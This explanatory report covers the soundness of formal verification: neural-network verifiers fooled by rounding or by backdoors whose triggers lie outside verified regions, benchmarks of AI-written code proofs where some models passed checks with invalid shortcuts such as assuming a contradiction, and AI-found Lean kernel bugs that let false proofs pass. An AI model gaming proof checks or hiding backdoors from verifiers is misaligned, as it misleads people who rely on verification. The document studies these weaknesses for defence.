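A verifier can instead account for rounding by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. To cover every machine, the bounds would have to hold for every order of addition. The bounds for the reversed switch would then include both 0 and 1, so the proof would correctly fail. But such bounds depend on how the deployed program does its arithmetic. A faster convolution algorithm or a chip with lower precision can invalidate them, so Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations each verifier's results cover.

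Another solution is to *quantise* the network, restricting its numbers to a coarse grid. If the exact result must be a multiple of 0.01 and the error is always less than 0.005, rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.01 recovers the exact result, whatever the order of addition. The verified and deployed networks then give identical results, but the developer has to train a network that works well under this restriction.

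One could also verify the network's program code directly, with tools that model each floating-point operation. This is the most faithful approach, but it has performed poorly so far. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a trial of general-purpose software verifiers on 912 instances, with 15 minutes for each. Most attempts were inconclusive, and 3% of all verdicts were wrong. The tool CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 incorrect ones. All the incorrect answers were false alarms about safe programs.

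Even the annual verification competition has to choose an implementation to check counterexamples. In earlier years, a counterexample could violate the property's constraints by a small tolerance, so the organisers could in principle have accepted both a proof and a counterexample for the same instance. Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the region and ran the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output violated the property only when they allowed an error of 10^−4, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample didn't count against tools that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the status of these cases still depends on the implementation.

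### Benchmarks with hidden counterexamples

Verifiers also have ordinary programming bugs, and competitions don't always expose them. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is correct. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision-transformer benchmark, and no competitor found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

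In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain known counterexamples. For each region, they picked a point near the edge and trained the network to mislabel it by a small margin but resist attacks everywhere else in the region. They then ran strong attacks, with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and kept only the counterexamples that these attacks failed to find, which left 206 in 26 small networks. They also included instances without planted counterexamples so that a developer couldn't assume every property was false.

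Three of the verifiers they tested reported proofs of properties that were false:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made up to 10 false claims each, all on networks that average neighbouring values. Both tools use the same library to calculate bounds, and that library assumed that the averaging window always moves by its own width. The developers have fixed the bug.
- The 2023 version of Marabou made 29 false claims, on vision transformers and on a network that uses the tanh function instead of ReLU. Its developers suspected a problem in how it interacts with Gurobi, but they didn't find the exact cause.

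α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared a bug, so they could have confirmed each other's false proofs. Agreement between tools is therefore not reliable evidence unless the tools are independent. A clean result on the benchmark is useful but limited evidence, because the benchmark contains only some kinds of layers.

The 2025 competition included a version of SoundnessBench in which every instance had a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues note that any reported proof therefore probably indicated a bug.

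### Certificates for network proofs

With a certificate, users can check a reported proof without having to trust the whole verifier.

Take the two-neuron network from the last section, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1, and call the two ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂. To prove that y is always less than 3/2, we assume that y is at least 3/2 and look for a contradiction. The linear bounds on the two neurons give the first two of these inequalities, and the assumption gives the third:

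> h₁ − x/2 ≤ 1/2
>
> h₂ + x/2 ≤ 1/2
>
> −h₁ − h₂ ≤ −3/2

Adding the three inequalities cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −1/2, which is impossible. The certificate is the list of multipliers 1, 1, 1, which means that each inequality is used once. A checker confirms that the inequalities follow from the network and the assumption, multiplies each by its multiplier, adds them, and confirms that the result is false.

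*Farkas' lemma* guarantees that if no values satisfy a set of linear inequalities, some list of non-negative multipliers combines them into a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. Finding the multipliers may take a long computation, but checking them takes only one round of multiplication and addition. If the checker uses exact fractions, the search can use inexact floating-point arithmetic, because the check will reject any list that rounding errors have made invalid.

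When the proof requires splitting into cases, the certificate is a tree. An example is the earlier proof that the output of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) exceeds x by at most 0.1, which required a split on the sign of x. To get a contradiction, we assume an excess of at least 0.1:

> −h₁ + h₂ + x ≤ −0.1

If x ≥ 0, the first neuron gives h₁ − x ≤ 0, and −h₂ ≤ 0 because a ReLU is never negative. If x ≤ 0, then h₁ ≤ 0 and −h₂ − x ≤ 0. In both cases, adding the two inequalities to the assumption gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.1. The tree has one split and two leaves, with multipliers 1, 1, 1 at each leaf. The checker must also confirm that the two cases cover every x.

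Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, can produce such certificates. The certificates also include *lemmas*, which are bounds that Marabou derived along the way, each with its own proof. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, its input is at most 5. Certificates can become extremely large because Marabou records many lemmas that the final proof never uses, and because the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

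Isac and colleagues shorten proof certificates by working backwards. At each leaf, they find which bounds the contradiction depends on, then which lemmas produced those bounds, and so on, and delete everything else. They also look for dependencies the proof doesn't need. Their best method made certificates 37–82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30–88%, but verification itself took 7–20% longer.

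Producing certificates can also slow verification, because some of the techniques that make verifiers fast have no matching proof rule and users have to turn them off. One is *abstraction*, which replaces a network with a smaller one whose range of possible outputs includes every output of the original. If the smaller network never violates the property, neither does the original. For example, suppose two neurons always lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and the next neuron adds twice the first and subtracts the second. We can delete both and give the next neuron an input that can take any value between 0.3 and 0.6.

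In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part certificate for this case. One part proves that the smaller network covers everything the original can do, and the other proves the property for the smaller network. They design it for Marabou and CORA, a tool that merges neurons with similar bounds. They expect shorter certificates, but the work is preliminary and includes no measurements.

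All these certificates guard against faults in the verifier. They don't guarantee that the deployed network behaves like the verified one, because the inequalities describe exact arithmetic and the deployed network rounds its results.

### Verifying the checker or the verifier

A certificate can be trusted only as far as the program that checks it, so it helps if the checker is itself verified. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) cites a certified checker for Marabou's proofs, built in the automated reasoning system Imandra. The checker works after each run and establishes only that run's result, so the verifier can be as complicated as its developers like, but it has to produce a certificate each time, and the user has to check it.

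Davis and colleagues instead proved part of a verifier correct in advance. VeRAPAk, a tool written in Python, sends a region of inputs to an outside verifier. If the outside verifier can't reach a conclusion, VeRAPAk cuts the region into smaller boxes and tries again. A mistake in the cutting could leave some inputs unchecked. Davis and colleagues wrote a model of this procedure in Dafny and proved that the boxes cover the whole region, that they overlap only at their edges, and that the cutting eventually stops. The procedure is about 100 lines long, or about 400 with annotations and lemmas. Dafny checks everything in 2 minutes and 8 seconds on a desktop computer.

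The termination theorem is weak in practice. It holds because floating-point numbers have a smallest possible gap, so a range of 0.2 can be halved at most about 147 times. This rules out an endless loop, but with hundreds of pixels a run could still take far longer than anyone could wait.

The proof also assumes that the outside verifier is sound and that a sorting function from the Python library NumPy works correctly. The proof therefore rules out only one kind of fault in the verifier.

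The Dafny model uses exact real numbers, while the Python code uses floating point. Davis and colleagues checked whether the two agree by running the Python code on 100,000 random regions, and found no violations. But the tests allowed a relative error of 10^−4, so they could have missed a gap between two boxes even if the gap was hundreds of times wider than the random changes in Jia and Rinard's attack.

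### Attacks outside the region

An attacker can choose an image outside the verified region, even if the verifier is perfect and the deployed program matches the verified network exactly. With ε = 0.1, the region contains only images in which no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of the range from black to white. A small sticker can turn a few pixels from black to white. Shifting the whole picture sideways by one pixel can do the same along every sharp edge, and a person would hardly notice.

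The backdoor of Zombori and colleagues could evade verification without exploiting rounding error if its trigger lay outside the verified regions. For example, it could require the top-left pixel to be brighter than 0.5 instead of 0.05. That pixel is black in every test image, so changes within ε = 0.1 can't make it brighter than 0.1, and no image in the verified regions would trigger the backdoor. MIPVerify's figure of 4.38% would then be correct, and a certificate could confirm every proof behind it, but the attacker could still change the network's answer for any digit by making that pixel white.

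A separate theorem that lets the corner pixel take any value would expose this backdoor, but somebody would have to think of checking that pixel. Increasing ε for all pixels doesn't solve the problem, because at ε = 1 the region contains every possible image, and the property would hold only if the classifier gave them all the same label.

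## How much code can AI systems prove correct?

Once someone has stated a property of a neural network, a verifier can search for a proof with little help. Ordinary programs are harder to verify automatically because they contain loops and data structures that can be any size, and proofs about these need ideas that the checking software can't find alone. Language models can now supply many of those ideas. In a November 2026 test, the best model proved 89% of a set of small everyday algorithms correct, and half of a set of larger ones. There are also proofs about much bigger software, but the largest collection of them covers only whether the software can crash.

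### The generate-check-repair loop

To prove code correct, an AI system puts the code into a form the checker can handle, states the theorem, proposes the ideas the proof needs, runs the checker, reads the errors, and tries again.

Dafny and Verus check programs in the language the programmer used, so they can skip the first step. Lean proves theorems only about Lean definitions, so a program in another language needs a Lean counterpart. For Rust, the tools Charon and Aeneas can together produce one automatically. The translation makes hidden failures explicit. For example, adding two 32-bit numbers becomes an operation that returns either the sum or an error, so a proof that the program always returns a result has to show that the error can't occur.

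The theorem should then stay fixed, since a prover that could edit it might make its task easier. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system from Amazon Web Services in which the AI can change only the proof. EasyProver is also allowed to prove that the theorem is false.

Most of the difficulty lies in finding the ideas. Suppose the infusion pump keeps a list of the doses it has given, and a function returns the largest. In Dafny:

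```dafny
method Largest(doses: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |doses| > 0
  ensures m in doses
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |doses| ==> doses[i] <= m
{
  m := doses[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |doses|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |doses|
    invariant m in doses
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> doses[i] <= m
  {
    if doses[k] > m { m := doses[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The list can have any length, so Dafny can't check the loop pass by pass. It relies on *invariants*, statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The last invariant here means that m is at least as large as each of the first k doses. At the start, k is 1 and m is the first dose. Each pass compares m with the next dose and then raises k by one. When the loop stops, k equals the length of the list, so the invariant covers every dose, as the postcondition requires.

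If a model leaves out that invariant, the program is still correct, but Dafny reports that it can't prove the postcondition. If the model writes that m is at least as large as every dose in the whole list, Dafny rejects the invariant because it may be false when the loop starts. Either message identifies what to fix. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to add such annotations, which most software developers have never learned to write.

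In Lean, one could write the same function as a *fold*, which starts with the first dose and goes through the rest, always keeping the larger of two numbers. The natural proof is by induction: assume the claim for a shorter list and prove it for a list with one more dose. But after one step, the fold's starting value may no longer be the first dose, so the assumption doesn't apply. The model has to think of a more general lemma:

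> For every starting value s, the result is either s or one of the remaining doses, and it is no smaller than any of them.

This lemma does the same job as the Dafny invariant, but the model also has to prove it and derive the theorem from it.

The way the program is written can make this work easier. In *P³*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to show that a recursive function that compares the first number with the largest of the rest doesn't need the general lemma, because the induction follows the structure of the code. Their system therefore plans the program and the proof together before it writes either. Across four models and three benchmarks, it solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two simpler methods.

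Models also make different kinds of errors with different checkers. Zhao and colleagues found that models working in Dafny could usually write valid code and concentrate on the logic. In Verus they often wrote code that the tool couldn't parse, and in Lean they sometimes used lemmas that didn't exist. Fifteen rounds of repair nearly tripled Gemini-3 Flash's success rate in Dafny, while the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving early.

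Error messages give little help when the whole approach is wrong, because Lean can accept each step even if the approach can't complete the proof. To deal with this, EasyProver lets an agent give lemmas or alternative strategies to other agents, which each start with an empty history. They return a proof, a counterexample or partial findings, and the first agent decides which approach to continue.

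### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmark scores depend heavily on what the AI has to write. In a proof-only test, it receives the program and the specification and writes the proof. In other tests, it receives only the specification and writes both the program and the proof, which lets it choose a program that is easy to verify. If it also writes the specification, somebody has to judge whether that specification is good.

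*AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) introduces a proof-only benchmark and lists the best earlier scores on five others. AEGIS, in the last row, is a proof-only benchmark by Ganguly and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Material covered | Best reported score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 782 | Annotations for existing Dafny programs | 67.8% |
| CLEVER | 161 | Specifications, code and proofs in Lean | 8.7% |
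| VERINA | 189 | Specifications, code and proofs in Lean | 3.2% |
| Vericoding | 2,361 in Lean | Code and proofs from a specification | 17.9% |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | Code and proofs from a specification | 11.7% in Lean |
| AutoSpec | 159 | Proofs about translated Rust programs | 73.0% |
| AEGIS | 2,000 | Proofs about translated Rust programs | 52.7% |

The largest change was on VERINA, where EasyProver settled all 189 tasks in October 2026 using Anthropic's Fable 5 model with no additional training. The comparison with 3.2% exaggerates the progress somewhat, because the earlier models had one attempt each, while EasyProver can run dozens of agents at once. EasyProver also got credit for proving a statement false, and Zhao and colleagues cite a finding by the company Harmonic that 10% of VERINA's specifications contained errors. Such errors appear to be more common in CLEVER, where Sosso, Arora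 and Spitters (2026, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*) judged 80 of the 161 specifications arguably wrong.

The Vericoding benchmark has more than 12,000 tasks across Dafny, Verus and Lean. Its published success rates were over 80% in Dafny and 40% in Verus, but Zhao and colleagues argue that many very simple tasks inflated them. They built AlgoVeri in response, with harder problems and specifications that mean the same thing in all three systems.

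To score on AlgoVeri, a solution had to pass the proof checker, and a language model had to judge that the program was the algorithm the task described. Lean accepted GPT-5.3 Codex's solutions to 18 of the 77 problems, but only 9 also passed the language model's check. In Dafny, that check reduced Gemini-3 Flash's total from 43 to 31. Some solutions used invalid shortcuts, such as assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A slow sorting method satisfies the same specification as a fast one, so a valid proof doesn't guarantee that the program is what the user wanted.

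AutoSpec gives the clearest evidence that the models themselves have improved. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 116 of AutoSpec's 159 programs correct, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 proved 6 with the same tools and the same limit of 100 tool calls. Current models also differ widely, with GPT-6 Sol second at 30. Li and Wang wrote the specifications by hand and accepted a proof only if a separate check found that it hadn't changed the theorem or added non-standard axioms.

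However, these proofs are about idealised arithmetic. Aeneas has no model of floating-point numbers, so Li and Wang replaced them with exact fractions or real numbers. They also replaced many fixed-size integers with unlimited ones. For example, a function that returns (a + b)/2 for two signed 32-bit integers fails when both are 2 billion, because their sum is too large for 32 bits. With unlimited integers the function correctly returns 2 billion, so a proof of the idealised version would miss the fault.

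The programs in AEGIS keep fixed-width machine integers. An agent writes Rust solutions to competitive programming problems, Aeneas translates them, and each translation must give the same outputs as the original on the test cases. Solutions to 2,045 of the 2,356 problems made it through these steps. Another agent then writes statements about the programs. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each statement in a sample of 2,000 and proved 1,054. Some of the other 946 may not be failures of the prover, because the second agent was also told to write false statements, such as claims with a missing precondition.

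Competitive programming problems usually involve one self-contained function. Li and colleagues built Lean4Commit0 from 108 real open-source libraries, most of them in Python, with several functions from each. Some of its 519 theorems connect different functions. In Fabric, for instance, a tool for running commands on remote computers, settings have levels of priority. If a program sets the same option at a low level and then at a higher one, a later lookup must return the higher-level value. Establishing this requires a theorem that covers both setting and looking up options. The AI writes a new Lean implementation of the selected functions, so the benchmark doesn't test the libraries themselves.

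### Proofs about 123 compiled libraries

OSS-Verify, the project by Anthropic and Theorem, worked with existing libraries. It didn't need a new specification for each one because Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had fuzz harnesses for them. Every harness must exit normally, whether it tests an image decoder or a font library, so people could check one general definition instead of 123 different ones. The harnesses also covered the functions that developers had already decided were worth exposing to hostile data.

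According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project proved the property for 239 entry points, or about two per library. Sources disagree on the total length of the proofs. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts it at 180 million lines, while Keles writes of a billion. The smaller number fits better with a typical proof of about 600,000 lines, since 239 proofs of that length would total roughly 140 million. One such proof is longer than the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, though line count is a poor measure of the intellectual difficulty of proofs about machine code.

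Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. If some file makes the harness crash, the theorem is false and cannot be proved. The attempt fails at a particular point, for example where the proof needs an index to be smaller than the length of a buffer. The model can then work backwards to check whether a real file could make the index too large. Random testing finds the bug only if it happens to generate such a file, but the prover reaches the dangerous instruction even if no test ever has.

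A decompression library that returned the wrong data every time could still satisfy the theorem if it exited normally and the harness didn't check the result. The theorem also doesn't cover functions that no harness calls.

The proofs also apply only to executables compiled for RISC-V that include musl, a small version of the C standard library, which provides basic operations such as comparing text. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different C library, glibc, which the computer loads separately when the program starts. The proofs are still good evidence about those versions, because a fault in the source code, such as writing past the end of a buffer, would probably appear in the RISC-V executable as well. But a different compiler or C library can introduce its own faults.

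### Source code and machine code

Source-level proofs leave the compiler in the trusted base, and compilers can change a program in ways that matter for security. Suppose a program overwrites a password with zeros after using it. Because nothing reads the zeros, the compiler may remove the overwrite to save time. A proof about the source could then correctly show that the password is erased, even though the executable leaves it in memory.

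Source-level proofs also need an accurate mathematical version of the source code. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 translate functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean line by line. They tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, or 16% of CPython, and the Lean code was 613,318 lines long. The project produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory.

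Those bugs are valuable even if some copies are inexact, because anyone can reproduce them in real Python. The theorems depend more on exact copying, because a theorem proved about a copy may not hold for the C code if the two differ on an input that the tests missed.

Proofs about machine code remove both problems because they start from the instructions that the processor executes. Keles also points out that verifying source code requires a model of each programming language, while programs in all of them compile to the same few instruction sets. However, people then have to trust a model of the processor and of how the operating system runs programs.

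| Starting point | Example | Trusted without proof |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written copy of the source | CPython | The match between copy and source, and the compiler |
| Automatic translation of the source | AutoSpec, AEGIS | The translator and the compiler |
| Machine code | OSS-Verify | The models of the processor and operating system |

All three also depend on the specification, the proof checker and the hardware, and they can depend on code that runs alongside the verified program. For example, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which supports every compiled Lean program.

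The operating-system and processor models are large and can contain mistakes, as Keles stresses. But many programs can use the same model, so the work of checking it benefits all of them. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's proofs about the Signal messaging software contain 6.5 million lines and rest on only about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model.

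Proofs about machine code are harder to write and maintain than proofs about source code. The compiler turns a loop over a list into jumps and memory addresses, and the proof has to recover the structure that the compiler discarded. The theorem also applies to only one executable. If a new compiler version rearranges the instructions, the developers have to adapt or replace the proof, even if the source code hasn't changed.

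The security company Zellic and its partner V12 tried this approach on x86, a much more complicated instruction set than RISC-V. They began in mid-September 2026 and published a first result on 30 October. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, believes this result is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 Linux program built with glibc, from when Linux launches the program until it exits.

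Much of the work concerned code that runs before the program's own code begins. On x86, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions during start-up as musl does on RISC-V. Glibc also chooses versions of common functions to suit the processor. In musl, the function that compares two pieces of text compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions with 4 jumps. The version that glibc selected has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, and uses special operations that process many characters at once.

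Zellic proved that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. A run may instead crash or get stuck during start-up, but the theorem still limits what it can do before then, including what it can output. The proof assumes that the processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine, that Linux grants the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program. The model covers only single-threaded programs with glibc built into the executable, whereas most programs load glibc separately. Zellic has shown that proofs about x86 and glibc are possible, but it hasn't yet covered as many libraries as OSS-Verify.

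### Programs that still defeat the systems

The hardest programs to verify are those whose correctness depends on a whole data structure. A *red-black tree*, for example, stores sorted data so that searches stay fast. Each entry is coloured red or black, and every path from top to bottom must contain the same number of black entries. Zhao and colleagues explain that models can often verify a single rotation, which rearranges a few neighbouring entries. Insertion is much harder because the proof has to show that all paths still have the same number of black entries after all the rearranging.

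Graph algorithms pose a similar problem. A program that explores a network of roads may only need to mark the towns it has visited, but proving it correct may also require recording how it reached each town and showing that no unvisited town could still change the answer. This requires *ghost state*, extra variables that exist only for the proof. The model has to work out which variables to add without guidance from the program.

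Newer models have reduced these difficulties without removing them. On AutoSpec, Opus 5.5 verified 17 of 34 graph programs and 12 of 20 matrix programs. GPT-6 Sol verified two graph programs and no matrix programs, and the other six agents verified none of either kind. Success rates also fell as programs grew. Opus 5.5 verified 89% of the smaller programs, which average 87 lines of Rust, and 50% of the larger ones, which average 289. Commercial software often has hundreds of thousands of lines, so proving it completely correct is a much larger task than verifying these programs.

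In the successful proofs, Li and Wang found that a typical theorem took about 8 to 10 steps, but the largest 10% of theorems contained almost half of all the steps. Most of these large theorems were about loops, recursion and invariants. The agents also struggled to navigate Aeneas and its supporting libraries. General advice that didn't mention any particular test program substantially improved the agents' results, so some of the failures came from unfamiliarity with the tools rather than a lack of mathematical ability.

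A bad early decision can waste a lot of work. Li and colleagues describe an attempt to verify deletion from a variety of red-black tree. The agent wrote a deletion procedure, then tried to prove it correct, and failed after producing 6,344 lines. Another attempt used a different procedure, which rebuilt parts of the tree, and succeeded in 1,176 lines. The system that planned the program and proof together needed 1,105. Fixing individual errors probably would not have rescued the failed attempt, because the procedure itself was the problem.

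Long proofs also strain the software around the model. Language models can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, and failed attempts produce a lot of it. In one example from EasyProver, the successful proof step was about 30 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models read), but the record of all the attempts was about 30,000. EasyProver therefore returns only the step that worked. Its hardest proofs used more than 300 agents, too many for one computer to serve, so Ganguly and colleagues spread the checking over a pool of machines. They keep Lean's mathematical library loaded on each machine because loading it takes tens of seconds, while a check on a machine that is ready takes about 0.2 seconds.

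Automated solvers have a different weakness. A small change to a program can alter the solver's search so that it no longer finds a proof it found before. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Z3's proofs broke too easily after minor edits to be practical for verifying whole programs. This is a serious drawback for software that developers change every day, because each edit may require new annotations even if the code behaves the same.

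Finally, people still do much of the work that determines what a proof is worth. The hand-written specifications in AutoSpec average 87 lines, for programs that average 171. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is specifications, models and assumptions. They discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude write formal models of one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus welcome the fixes, but they don't think a run like this can establish that the code is correct, because the same AI chose both the model of the code and the properties to check.

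## Can a proof checker accept a false proof?

We can trust the proofs in the last section only as much as we trust the programs that checked them, and those programs have bugs. *Contradiction?* (Himmel, 2021) reports that a development version of Lean 4 accepted a one-line proof of *False*, Lean's name for a proposition that should have no proof. A theorem in Lean's library stated that 1 modulo 0 (the remainder on dividing 1 by 0) is 1, but Lean calculated it as 0, and combining the two results gives 1 = 0.

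One contradiction like this is enough to prove anything. If 1 = 0, then every whole number a equals 0, because a = a × 1 = a × 0 = 0. All whole numbers are then equal, so a dose of 500 is no larger than a cap of 5, and we could prove `limitDose_safe` for a function that returns every request unchanged. Lean doesn't need arithmetic for this. A proof of "False implies B" is a function that takes a proof of False and returns a proof of B. Because False has no cases to handle, Lean provides such a function for every B.

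A proof that doesn't use the contradiction is still good. But we can't tell whether a proof is good from the checker's approval, because the checker also accepts proofs that do use the contradiction.

Designers keep the kernel small because only a fault in the kernel should be able to do this much damage. Carneiro writes in *Lean4Lean* that the developers of Lean wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, whose many interacting features had repeatedly led to soundness bugs. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. In Lean 4, the developers extended the kernel for speed, adding arithmetic on large numbers, direct access to the fields of a data structure, and support for *nested inductive types*. All three additions were involved in the faults of 2026.

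### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. It had no gaps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. But *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited a bug in the kernel. The same bug could have been used to "prove" any other statement.

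A programmer defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. For example, a tree is a node with a list of smaller trees attached. This definition is nested because the new type, tree, appears inside another type, list. To check it, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with a special-purpose type and checks the resulting simpler version.

Some types have a parameter that their contents never mention. For example, a type of boxes could have one parameter for what the box contains and another for a label. If a definition puts trees into labelled boxes, the simpler version of the definition only needs to describe the contents, so it omits the label, which Lean's kernel therefore never checked. The label could be a meaningless expression, such as one that uses a number as a function, and accepting a definition that contains such an expression can lead to a proof of False.

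Writing Lean in the usual way would not trigger this, because the software that translates the text for the kernel checks the label first. The attack needs *metaprogramming*, which is code that runs inside Lean and can send definitions straight to the kernel. De Moura calls suggestions to restrict metaprogramming misguided, because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

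Nanoda did check the label, but it had an unrelated fault. An expression that extracts a field from a data structure includes the name of the structure's type, and nanoda didn't verify that name. Kumar's proof put an expression with the wrong type name in the place that Lean's kernel skipped. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

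On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released it the same day. In the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), they advised anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

### The bug hunts

AI systems had already found such faults elsewhere. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. Experts gave it hints, so the result doesn't show what the model could have done alone. The design of the two kernels may explain part of the difference. Rocq has a component that checks whether a recursive function is acceptable, and Lean's kernel doesn't need one. Carneiro describes this component as a past source of soundness bugs.

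The clean result for Lean was weak evidence that its kernel was sound. On 22 July, three days before Kumar published his disproof, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only with a program running in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a false theorem accepted.

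After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the kernel for more bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, including the fixes for Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug. Five of the changes fixed soundness bugs, and a sixth fixed a possible one. Two of the five confirmed bugs, including the Collatz bug, could let a false proof pass even when a user exported it and rechecked it with the official kernel in a separate process.

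The search continued, and the developers released more fixes on 21 August, three days before de Moura published a second postmortem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes several quite different faults.

One bug was in a shortcut for comparing expressions. The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, and it kept a record of the pairs that had passed. If a matched b and b matched c, it also treated a and c as equal. That inference is valid, but the kernel's direct test sometimes misses a true equality. The kernel could therefore reject a and c as equal and later accept them, depending on what it had compared in between. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to make the kernel build a recursion rule that didn't match its own type, and derived False from the mismatch.

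Another fault involved how Lean's kernel distinguishes proofs from data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal. Suppose the proposition is that some prime number is less than 4. One proof might use 2 and another 3. Extracting the number from each proof would then prove that 2 = 3, so the kernel has to prevent such extraction. Before extracting a field from a value, the kernel tested whether the value was a proof. But when the test could not reach an answer, it returned "no" instead of an error, and the kernel skipped the safeguard. The developers had to fix this twice because another file contained a copy of the faulty test.

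Some faults were in supporting software rather than in the logic. Lean's runtime, which manages memory, counts the references to each object with a 32-bit counter. An attacker with at least 18 GB of free memory could make this counter overflow. The kernel could then keep using memory that the runtime had released, and an attacker could use that to prove False. Lean's portable Linux releases also used an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, that gave wrong results in rare cases.

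All these bugs required a deliberately constructed input. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has yet to see an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody explicitly asked it to. That is reassuring about the proofs AI systems have written so far, but it's only one developer's experience, and someone who wants a false proof can ask an agent to exploit a bug.

### A contradiction outside the kernel

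In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* traces the fault behind it to a function that extracts part of a text string. Trail of Bits researchers found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method.

Many Lean functions have both a logical definition, which the kernel uses in proofs, and compiled code, which runs much faster. The two should always give the same result. But when someone called one such function to get one byte at an astronomically large position in a text, the logical definition returned an empty text and the compiled code returned the whole original text. A proof that used both could show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction any statement can be proved, including false ones.

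Lean's kernel doesn't normally trust compiled code. An author can use the `native_decide` command to settle a question by running compiled code, but Lean then records the result as an additional axiom. Anyone who lists the axioms behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem will see this one. The kernel correctly derived the conclusion from its axioms, but one of them was false.

Himmel's 2021 contradiction arose from a similar mismatch, but Lean reported that the proof used no axioms, so readers had no warning.

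Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after Trail of Bits reported it, and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. But fixing one function doesn't make compiled code trustworthy in general. Carneiro calls proving things by running compiled code "unsound by design", because a programmer can attach compiled code to a definition without proving that the two agree. Many mathematics projects, including Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, don't use this method.

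For basic arithmetic there is a better solution. Before Carneiro's checker uses fast addition, it confirms that the definition of addition satisfies these two equations:

> a + 0 = a
>
> a + (n + 1) = (a + n) + 1

By induction on the second number, these determine every sum, so the fast method and the definition must agree.

### Do independent checkers catch these faults?

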